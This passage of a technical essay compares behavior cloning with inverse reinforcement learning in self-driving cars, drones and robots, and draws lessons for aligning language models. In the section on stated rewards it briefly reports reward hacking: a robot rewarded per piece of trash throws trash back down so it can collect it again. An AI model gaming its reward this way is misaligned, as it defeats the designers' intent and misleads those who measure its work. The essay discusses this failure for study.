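# Imitation versus inferred objectives: lessons from self-driving cars and robots for AI alignment

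## Copying actions or inferring goals: the two approaches

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers have trained self-driving cars this way since the late 1980s, and later used the same method for walking robots, drones and robot arms. It suits tasks like driving, which, as Bagnell (2015) observes in *An Invitation to Imitation*, people can demonstrate but find hard to program by hand. A machine can use the recordings in two main ways. It can copy the demonstrator's actions, or it can infer the goal behind them and plan its own way to reach it.

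The same choice comes up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody has written down what people want in a form that a computer could safely optimize, so developers try to learn it from what people do and what they approve of. Engineers working on self-driving cars and robots faced this problem earlier, and their machines' successes and crashes are evidence about which kind of learning still works in situations that differ from the recorded demonstrations.

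### One recording, learned in two ways

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a simple highway. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic. It has five possible *actions*: steer into the left, middle or right lane, or drive on the left or right verge. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, described by fifteen numbers called features. Five record which lane or verge the car is in, and ten record the distance to the closest car in that lane. Since the car cannot slow down, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the researchers drove for two minutes, producing 1,200 samples at ten per second. Such a recording is a *demonstration*, a record of what a person or other expert observed and did while performing the task.

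A complete decision problem also needs a model of how each action changes the state, and a *cost function*, which assigns a number to how bad each situation or action is. Many papers instead use a *reward function*, where reward is negative cost, and the choice between them is mostly habit. In imitation learning, nobody supplies a cost or reward function. The driver presumably had priorities but did not write them down.

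*Behavior cloning* treats the driver's action in each of the 1,200 samples as the correct answer for the recorded state. It uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Training maximizes the average of log π(a|s) over the recording, where s is the recorded state, a is the driver's action and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) use this objective at the self-driving company Waymo in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, with steering and acceleration as the actions. A sample to which the policy gives a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1 to the total, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds about −4.6, so training raises the probability of whatever the driver did. The formula has no term for collisions, and it gives a sample from an unnecessary lane change on an empty road the same weight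 as one from a swerve that prevented a crash.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which control engineers call inverse optimal control, tries to recover the missing priorities. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as inferring a reward function that explains the demonstrations, meaning one under which they look close to optimal. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver's reward was a weighted sum of the fifteen features, R(s) = w · φ(s), so they only had to find the weights w. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the recorded driving scores better than every alternative policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the alternatives and repeats.

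After a demonstration of careful driving, the weights included −0.077 for a collision, −0.044 for the left verge and +0.032 for the right lane, compared with about +0.008 for each of the other two lanes. In another demonstration, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the weight on collisions was +0.234. These weights are easy to interpret, but Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory makes guarantees only about how well the resulting policy performs, not about the individual weights.

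Weights cannot steer a car without a *planner*, the part of a robot that compares possible future paths and picks one that scores well under those weights. To compare paths, the planner needs a model of how traffic moves. A cloned policy can act immediately, but it contains only responses and no record of their purpose.

### Why goals might generalize better

The main argument for inferring goals is that a driver's goals, such as not hitting things, stay the same even though the steering changes with every street. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of course notes from Stanford University, gives the example of crossing a city as quickly as possible. A cloned policy memorizes that the expert turned right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. A learner that infers the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and no stop signs can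 apply it anywhere on the map. The notes add that an expert's best action may be the wrong one for a machine with a different body. A loaded truck that brakes where a car driver braked will hit what the car avoided, whereas a planner that accounts for the truck's braking distance and aims to avoid collisions, as the driver did, will brake earlier.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the case for inferring objectives its standard wording. It called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* quotes that line as the reason for using inverse reinforcement learning. Bagnell wrote in 2015 that "cost functions generalize more broadly" than policies, and advised engineers to learn costs and plan with them wherever the computation is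 feasible.

Bagnell cites Ng and Russell to support the sentence. Abbeel and Ng describe the same idea as a presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning is founded. So the idea entered the literature as a sensible premise, and in practice it is a hypothesis.

Abbeel and Ng ran an early test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 regions. Their method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrated paths. A learner that repeated the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random everywhere else needed far more. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because the hidden rewards were sums of exactly the features given to the algorithm, and random movement in unfamiliar squares is about the weakest form of cloning. A neural network would at least interpolate. The experiment also used only one grid, so it tested performance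 in unvisited parts of a familiar environment.

The bolder form of the hypothesis is that an inferred reward can transfer to a changed environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a learner that infers drivers' reward on a closed test track and then optimizes it on city streets, where actions can have different consequences. But many different rewards fit the same driving, and they can favor different behavior on streets where nobody has driven. In a small worked example, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds that a cloned policy can behave meaninglessly in a new environment, and that planning with an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations can also produce behavior that has little to do with the expert's. Transfer is possible, but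 the demonstrations have to come from environments whose dynamics differ enough, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) restate in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a car, that might mean wet roads as well as dry ones. Because expert demonstrations are expensive, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues propose a way to choose the environments that most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

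A cost function is also limited by the perception system that supplies its features, so a robot told to "avoid obstacles" can avoid only those the system detects. Bagnell reports that in work on off-road robots, nearly every software change required engineers to check or modify the module that assigned costs.

### Stated rewards, and a method between copying and inferring

Engineers can also skip the inference and write the reward themselves. They usually use such a *stated reward* with *reinforcement learning* (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Lu and colleagues' collision term, for example, equals min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle. It is zero at any gap above one meter, −0.4 at 60 centimeters and −1 at contact. Much of the later work on driving adds terms like this to imitation.

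It is harder to write a reward that covers all of good driving. Abbeel and Ng list following distance, pedestrians, speed, the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of frequent lane changes, but say that although they drive competently, they could not confidently specify the weights. A badly chosen reward can lead to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. In an example from the Stanford notes, a robot rewarded for each piece of trash it collects throws the trash back on the ground to pick it up again. Even a sound safety reward can produce odd driving. Lu and colleagues warn that a policy trained with RL alone may be technically safe but still swerve unnaturally, or get stuck where progress depends on behaving as other drivers expect.

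A stated reward shapes the policy during training. A vehicle can also have a *safety filter*, a set of hand-written checks that run while it drives and can reject a proposed action before the vehicle carries it out, without changing the policy.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, GAIL, that sits between cloning and IRL. They asked why a learner whose aim is to act like the expert should recover a cost function at all. Many IRL algorithms solve a whole reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the costs, and the output is still not an action. GAIL instead matches the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, which records how often each combination of situation and action comes up:

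ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Cloning fits only the factor π(a|s). It leaves out the sum over time steps t, which uses a discount factor γ below one and measures how often the policy's own driving brings the car into situation s. In GAIL, one network learns to tell the policy's situations and actions from the demonstrator's, and RL adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart.

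Ho and Ermon also proved that if nothing restricts or penalizes the choice of cost function, IRL followed by RL yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The costs act as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match. This result makes the distinction between copying and inferring less clear. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) compared the two families on simulated control tasks and attributed most of IRL's advantage over cloning to matching the states that the expert visits. An IRL system may therefore outperform a clone because it practiced in the environment, with little contribution from the inferred goal.

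The methods also differ in what a team must have before it can start. The table adapts a comparison by Lu and colleagues.

| Method | What training produces | Demonstrations | Simulator or model | Stated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | A policy | Yes | No | No |
| IRL with a planner | A cost function for the planner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL and relatives) | A policy | Yes | Yes, or practice in the real world | No |
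| RL with a stated reward | A policy | No | Yes, or practice in the real world | Yes |
| Imitation combined with a stated reward | A policy | Yes | Yes, or practice in the real world | Yes |

Cloning needs nothing but recordings, which probably explains much of its appeal to companies whose cars record all day.

### Open loop, closed loop and rare situations

A cloned policy does not control the car during training or in an *open-loop* test. The test gives the policy a recorded observation, compares its output with what the driver did, and moves on to the next recorded observation regardless of the output. In a *closed-loop* test, the output moves the car, so the next observation depends on where the car has gone. Results from the two tests can differ greatly. Bagnell describes a steering policy for a driving game that did about as well on new recordings as on its training data, but quickly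 drove off the road when it controlled the car.

When a system learns to drive by copying people's actions, its small errors can grow because of *covariate shift*, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the system's own actions lead it into. Good drivers seldom drift to the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back.

*Rare situations* are a separate problem from drift, although the two often occur together. Engineers call situations that seldom or never appear in the demonstrations the long tail. A car can drive perfectly and still meet one, such as a mattress that has fallen off a truck. Closed-loop practice teaches a policy to recover from its own drift, but it helps less with events that nobody thought to simulate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), treats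 novel situations as inevitable for robots that work outside factories and holds that no designer can list them all in advance.

Lu and colleagues explain why cloned policies are vulnerable in rare situations. Their training doesn't indicate which responses are dangerous, so they may respond unpredictably where examples are few, and the human driving in those examples may itself be poor. Because rarity is hard to measure, Lu and colleagues used a classifier's estimate of how likely a scene was to end in a collision or near miss as a proxy.

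On an ordinary stretch of highway, a car that imitates human drivers well and one that plans well from inferred goals behave much the same. They should behave differently when a mattress blocks the lane. If the hypothesis about goals is right, the planner brakes or steers around the mattress, provided its perception registers an obstacle, while the imitator might do anything. Did cars and robots with inferred costs in fact handle such cases better, and how did each kind fail? The type of failure matters because a machine that competently pursues a wrong goal poses a different danger from one that no longer acts competently, and calls for different precautions.

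The comparison is relevant to language models because developers train them in both ways. A model first learns to continue human-written text, which is close to behavior cloning. Developers then commonly train it further against a *reward model*, a network that has learned from human judgments to score answers. A reward model is an *inferred objective*, meaning a cost or reward function derived from human behavior or judgments. The costs that Abbeel and Ng extracted from two minutes of driving are another example. How well lessons from driving apply to language models is an open question, because a highway planner can simulate where the cars will go, while a conversation is less regular and so harder to simulate.

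## 1988–2011: why small copying errors grow

### ALVINN and the recoveries a good driver never shows

Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) described a neural network that used coarse camera images to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Bagnell calls the project the seminal work in imitation learning.

The network had 1,217 inputs: 960 pixels from a 30-by-32 video image, 256 values from a laser range finder, and one input indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. All the inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units that stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active output unit.

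This first version learned from artificial road scenes, not yet from a human driver. Pomerleau's software generated 1,200 scenes, each paired with the curvature that would bring the van to the road's center seven meters ahead. After 40 passes through them, the network came within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time on new artificial images. On the real van, it followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second, in sunny fall weather. A hand-programmed system at the university drove the same course twice as fast but had taken many months to tune, while the network trained in half an hour. At forks in the road, the network could indicate two very different directions at once, one for each branch, and the steering then often swung between them.

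In 1988, Pomerleau wanted to train his neural network on real roads while a person drove, but he recognized that a competent driver wouldn't show it how to recover from a mistake.

In 1991, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a way to create the missing examples. The network was now smaller, with only the camera as input, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, software made fourteen shifted copies of each camera image, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, so that the van seemed to be up to 1.75 meters off its line. To keep the perspective right, the software moved nearby parts of the scene further than distant ones. It also changed the driver's steering direction in each copy to one that would bring the van back on course. Each real image therefore provided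 fifteen training examples, including the original.

The network could also forget how to handle curves during a long straight stretch, so Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes. Each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten scenes that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of training, a network could drive by itself. Separate networks learned a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, and drove on them for up to half a mile at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's mechanical limit.

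The shifted images worked because Pomerleau could calculate the right steering for a displaced van without asking the driver. The calculation assumed that the driver would want to return to the original line, so a system built to copy was already relying in a small way on a stated objective. The method was also limited to mistakes that are simple to draw, since shifting an image sideways can't show what the road looks like after the van has cut off another car.

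### From Tε to T²ε

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) formalized Pomerleau's worry as a theorem. Suppose a task takes T decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner's action at step t differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the expert meets, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the task. An open-loop test estimates ε.

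Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation that the expert would also have reached. The probability that the first mistake falls on step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that, the recordings guarantee nothing. In the worst case the learner pays the full cost at step t and at every later step, T − t + 1 steps in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

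extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

If a learner errs once in a thousand decisions and each mistake stays isolated, the expected number of mistakes in a run of 100 decisions is Tε = 0.1. If each mistake makes every later decision wrong too, the expected number is about 5, or 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1). Roughly nine runs in ten still contain no mistake, but the others are wrong for half their length on average. Doubling the run to 200 decisions doubles the expected number of mistakes in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second.

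The bound for this example is 10 rather than 5 because ε is only an average. A learner could make all its errors on the first decision, getting it wrong in 10% of runs and losing all 100 steps each time. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites examples where the loss grows this fast, so no better bound holds for every task.

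In many tasks, errors compound less. Bagnell advises reading T as an effective horizon, which is how long one mistake can keep causing others. If a car makes five steering decisions a second and returns to its lane within two seconds of a mistake, the effective horizon is ten steps regardless of the trip's length, and the expected damage grows only in proportion to that length.

### DAgger

If the learner gets into situations that the expert never recorded, the expert can supply the right actions for those too. Ross and Bagnell had proposed methods that train over several episodes of interaction. One of them fitted a separate policy for each time step, which is hopeless for a long drive. The method that caught on was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It needs only one policy:

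1. The expert drives, and supervised learning fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The learner drives. For each situation it reaches, the expert gives the action that would have been right. The software records this action, but the car doesn't carry it out.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

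The guarantee for DAgger uses an ε measured in the learner's own situations and a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. The extra cost is at most about uTε. When the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. When one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. Driving has both kinds of mistake, since a car can correct a slight drift but can't undo a collision. The guarantee also requires that some policy can fit all the collected examples well. The formal proof covers only certain kinds of learners, though Bagnell reports that DAgger works remarkably well with others too.

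Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a linear policy steered it five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. With plain cloning, the kart fell off three or four times per lap, by Bagnell's figures, and more demonstrations did not help. The recorded laps were nearly all alike and contained almost nothing about recovering. With DAgger, which collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

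Both methods fitted the same simple kind of policy, so the difference comes from where the examples were collected. However, the test used a single track for both training and driving, so it covered recovery from drift but not rare situations.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against one because no recording showed how to get free. DAgger's policies learned to do so and covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, where a stage was roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the learner read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Cloning got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger 85.5%. Errors compounded less in this task because only a small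 part of each input depended on earlier outputs.

### A drone in the forest

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, tested DAgger outdoors on a 420-gram quadrotor. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while a linear policy steered it left or right, using texture, edges and motion in images from a single cheap camera. Human pilots dodge trees early, so the first recordings were mostly straight flight with trees off to the side. They contained none of the hard turns a drone needs when it is already heading for a trunk.

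Giving those answers was awkward because the pilot had to steer a drone that did not respond to the joystick. Without seeing the effect of each command, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and the policy could learn to do the same. Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen showing roughly where the current command would take the drone, and let the pilot label the video afterward at one-third speed. The pilot could also take over to prevent a crash, so the training data left out some of the most dangerous moments.

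After three rounds of training, the drone flew about 50 meters per failure in a park with roughly one tree per 12-by-12-meter square. In a forest with one tree per 3-by-3-meter square, where it flew faster and had a better camera, it flew about 40 meters per failure. Over 3.4 kilometers of flight, it avoided more than 680 trees. The human pilot flew about 80 meters per failure in the dense forest and more than 220 meters in the park without hitting anything, so Bagnell's description of the drone as nearly as effective as a human pilot seems generous.

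Most of the remaining failures had little to do with drift. Ross and colleagues attributed 29.3% of them to the camera's narrow view. Typically the drone dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Another 31.7% involved branches and leaves, which were rare in the training data, hard to see at low resolution, and hard even for the pilot to pick out. Excluding these two kinds of failure raises the average distance to about 120 meters in both places.

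More rounds of DAgger would probably not have fixed either problem. A policy that reacts only to the current image can't account for a tree it no longer sees, and an expert who can't see a branch can't label it correctly. Ross and colleagues suggest adding a wider view, memory, or a planner. Memory or a map would help with trees that have left the camera's view, but not with branches the camera doesn't pick up.

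### When cloning does better than the bound

Cloning often does far better than the T²ε bound. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) divided imitation problems into three regimes. They assumed unlimited data to study compounding errors alone.

In their easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data brings ε down to zero and no errors compound. In the hard regime, some error always remains, and the learner gets into situations that the expert never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert answers further questions, as in DAgger. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, some error remains, but the expert visits every situation the learner will reach, if only occasionally. If the learner reaches no situation more than C times as often as the expert, cloning's extra cost is at most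 the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. A simulator can improve on this without new answers from the expert. It shows where the learner tends to go, so training can give those parts of the recordings more weight, and the extra cost then grows only in proportion to T.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that many practical problems belong in this middle regime. That seems about half right for driving. People wander a little in their lanes and correct themselves, so recordings cover small drifts. But the new bound is tighter than the old one only while C times u is smaller than T. For a clone that reaches the edge of the road a thousand times as often as human drivers do, the new bound is no tighter over a run of 100 decisions.

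An open-loop test, which scores a policy on recorded driving, can also make driving look easier than it is. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a fraction of a second ago, so a policy that receives the previous action as an input can score well by repeating it. When that policy controls the car, it keeps braking once it has braked by mistake.

Some of the laboratory evidence against cloning is weaker than it looked. Ho and Ermon, among others, had reported weak results for cloning on simulated robot tasks. Spencer and colleagues repeated such experiments with better optimization and different kinds of models, and cloning did reasonably well. With 25 demonstrations each, their clones scored 5,349 on a two-legged walker, against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on another running robot, against 4,487. They did worse on a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, with large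 variation between runs. These tasks all fall in the easy regime, so they are a poor guide to how cloning performs on a road.

A 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra goes further. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), it shows that a longer task may do no harm at all if the clone trains on log loss, the same log π(a|s) objective that Waymo's researchers used. Log loss adds up over a recorded run, so minimizing it fits the probability of the whole run. The result assumes that the learner can closely match the expert's action probabilities in a demanding statistical sense. This is feasible when the actions are separate options, such as chess moves or words. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that no learner can meet the requirement when the expert is deterministic and its actions are continuous, as steering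 and acceleration are.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

The T²ε bound has the same difficulty with steering. It counts a step as a mistake whenever the two actions differ, even if the steering angles are only a hundredth of a degree apart. Even a very good clone therefore errs at every step, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. For a car, the size of each error and whether it grows are what matter. A deviation that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

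Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such exponential growth can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They assumed that the expert is smooth and deterministic, and that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and can't practice or ask questions. If the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic, or adds only noise that is the same in every situation, then for some of these systems its error in operation is exponentially larger than its error on the recordings.

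The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and there are too few demonstrations to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates the expert well enough on the recordings therefore destabilizes one of the two systems. In a simulation of a system built to be hard in this way, plain cloning drifted badly from the expert's path, and applying no control ended up closer to that path than every learned policy.

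In the same simulation, a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, drifted less than plain cloning. *Action chunking*, in which the robot commits to several actions before it looks again, reduced the drift further, presumably because a stable system damps small errors while the policy isn't reacting to them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same lower bound. Since no change in the learning procedure avoids this growth in errors, the paper studies changes in how robots execute actions and how people collect data.

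Not all of these assumptions fit a car. Its controls are continuous, but it isn't stable in the required sense, because it doesn't return to the middle of its lane when the driver lets go of the wheel. The worst case is harsher for unstable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in all of them. Another of their theorems is probably closer to driving. Plain cloning works with little compounding if the expert's corrections keep the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Pomerleau's shifted images supplied that kind of spread artificially.

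The exponential lower bound also applies to inverse reinforcement learning when the learner cannot practice in the environment. Inferring the driver's goal therefore does not protect against compounding errors if the machine still has to guess how the world responds to its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues note that methods that use knowledge of these dynamics can avoid the problem, though they may require a lot of computation. Engineers know much less about how other drivers respond to a car than about how the car responds to its steering wheel, which they know quite precisely.

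## 2000–2008: methods for inferring a cost function

In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear controller, a rule whose corrections are proportional to the error, is optimal for some cost function. He answered the question for systems with one input and one output. Bagnell traces inverse reinforcement learning, which was later used to infer drivers' goals from their behavior, back to Kalman's question.

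A simple example is inferring a driver's cost function from how they return a car to the middle of its lane. Let x be the car's distance from the middle and u the speed at which the driver moves it sideways. Suppose the driver minimizes the total over time of qx² + ru², where q sets the cost of being off center and r the cost of correcting. The best rule is then u = −kx, with k = √(q/r). A driver who corrects at a rate of half the offset per second has k = 0.5, so q must be a quarter of r. Only this ratio can be inferred from the driving, because q = 1 and r = 4 lead to the same behavior as q = 100 and r = 400.

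The answer is this simple because the example allows only two kinds of cost. Kalman could also start from the controller's complete formula, while a team building a robot usually has only recordings. According to Bagnell, the methods machine-learning researchers developed from 2000 on need only recordings and apply to nearly any problem with states, actions and transition probabilities. The ambiguity is much worse with these methods because they allow many more possible costs.

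### Why a cost of zero explains everything

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out to describe every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, writes their condition as a set of inequalities for every action a:

(Pₐ − P*)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≤ 0

R lists the reward in each state. P* holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the expert drives, and Pₐ holds the corresponding probabilities for a driver who always chooses action a. The term (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each state. The condition therefore requires that the expert could never gain by choosing action a once and then driving as before.

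Setting every reward to zero satisfies these inequalities for any policy. Under that reward, a driver who weaves across four lanes is as optimal as one who keeps right. Many other rewards also fit the same behavior. Someone who stays in the right lane for a whole recording may value that lane or may dislike changing lanes. If a ramp later puts the car in the left lane, only a driver who values the right lane will move over. More data of the same kind doesn't resolve this ambiguity. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out, Russell observed in 1998 that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behavior.

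Many rewards can fit the same expert behavior, so Ng and Russell used a heuristic: they chose the reward that makes the expert's actions look better than the alternatives by the widest margin. They capped the size of the rewards, because multiplying them all by ten would widen the margin tenfold. An optional penalty favors solutions with few nonzero rewards. The result is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The method assumes that the expert acts optimally, and nothing in a recording of a driver shows that the driver's real priorities are the ones that make other ways of driving look worst.

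### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng got around the ambiguity by no longer requiring the true reward. For a policy π, they add up how much of each feature it collects over time, discounting later steps:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w · φ, a policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's expected feature totals. Two policies with the same expected feature totals therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights. If the learner's totals are only within ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, their expected rewards differ by at most ε.

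Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm reaches such a match in a limited number of rounds, though it may have to mix several policies, choosing one at random before each trip. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, since the learner only has to do about as well as the demonstrator. The method makes a strong assumption that the listed features cover what the driver cares about, but if the true reward deviates slightly from a weighted sum of those features, the extra loss is proportionally small.

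"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2004) gives a very cautious formula for how many demonstrations suffice. With 15 features, the formula gives about 77,000 demonstrations for staying within 5% of the largest possible total reward with 95% confidence. In the paper's simulated highway experiment, the learned policies matched the demonstrated driving fairly closely with only one demonstration per style. For example, the careful driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4%.

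The weights themselves were less trustworthy. The driver who tried to hit other cars never left the road on either side, yet the learned weight was −0.110 for the left verge and −0.006 for the right. Nothing in the demonstration supports this twentyfold difference. It did no harm on that highway, where the learned policy also stayed off both verges, but a planner that used these weights on another road would penalize driving on the left verge far more heavily than driving on the right.

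The guarantee covers only the situations that produced the expert's totals, because the proof compares the expert and the learner in the same traffic. On a road with stopped trucks, the expert would have collected different totals, which nobody has measured. Rare events also have little effect on how closely the averages match. The careful driver's collision figure was zero, and that of the policy learned from it was 0.0001. At ten samples a second, this is roughly one sample in collision every 17 minutes, which would be unacceptable on a real highway.

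### Costs that reproduce a path

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) worked on outdoor robots whose planner divides a map into cells, gives each cell a cost and finds the route with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually set those costs by hand, with much trial and error. They instead looked for costs that would make the planner reproduce a demonstrator's routes, and dropped the assumption that the demonstrator has a reward function.

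For every other route across the same map, they required

cost(teacher's route) ≤ cost(other route) − loss(other route)

The loss measures how far a route departs from the teacher's, for instance by counting the cells it enters that the teacher did not. A shortcut across a meadow that enters six such cells must cost at least six units more than the teacher's detour. This rules out the zero solution, which would give both routes the same cost. Because real demonstrations are seldom consistent, the method allows violations of this requirement but penalizes them.

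Training alternates between planning a route and correcting the costs. The planner finds the lowest-cost route after subtracting the losses, so the wrong routes it is most likely to choose come up early. The software then raises the cost of features that appear more in this route than in the teacher's and lowers the cost of those that appear less. Because the objective is convex, the procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

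Ratliff and colleagues also gave a guarantee for a robot that plans on one map after another and sees the teacher's route after each attempt. If a single set of weights w* would satisfy the margins on all n maps, the total loss is at most ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The bound on the average loss per map falls by a factor of more than six between 10 maps and 1,000. The guarantee covers new terrain only if the same weights would satisfy the margins there too.

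In one experiment, the planner learned to follow roads in a separate part of a satellite image from a single example route that kept to a road, and it learned to hide in trees from a single route through them. A second experiment used laser scans from a helicopter and compared the method with a classifier that copied the teacher's next move. The classifier typically predicted 70% to 85% of moves correctly, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly. Ratliff and colleagues had trouble finding good features for it, so a better classifier might have narrowed the gap. They also had a person label areas as low or high cost. The labels looked sensible but produced clearly worse routes than the method did, even though the labeler had seen the costs that the method learned from the same data.

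The experiments gave some support to the idea that costs generalize better than actions, at least in new areas with familiar types of terrain. Engineers could also add their own knowledge, for example by requiring that one area cost at least twice as much as another. LEARCH, a later method by Ratliff and Bagnell, applied the same approach to rough terrain like that crossed by the off-road robot Crusher.

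### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Margins suit a teacher who is consistent. Taxi drivers going between the same two places take different routes, and often no cost function makes every one of them the best by a clear margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated this variation as part of the model:

P(path) = exp(−cost(path)) / Z

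Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.72.

The formula comes from solving a problem that Abbeel and Ng left open. Many different distributions over paths can match the expert's feature totals, and some favor particular paths without support from the data. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the highest *entropy*, which is the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. It has this exponential form, and its weights are also the ones that make the recorded paths most probable.

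To find the weights, the software compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with those the model predicts. If drivers use more interstate than predicted, it lowers the cost of an interstate mile. Training stops when the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal reward still holds, now with a single policy. Bagnell adds that no other forecasting method with the same feature information can guarantee a smaller predictive loss. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues needed an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior.

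The model allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, but assumes that they become exponentially rarer as their cost increases. If drivers consistently misjudge something, the inferred cost function includes that error as if it were a preference.

They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described a route by its turns and its miles on each kind of road. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's. The figure was 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for maximum margin planning.

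The inferred costs carried over to new trips, but they did only modestly better than a plain estimate of travel time. The new trips were ordinary ones on the same road network, so the drivers had already had a chance to reveal every cost that the test required.

### The cone and the truck

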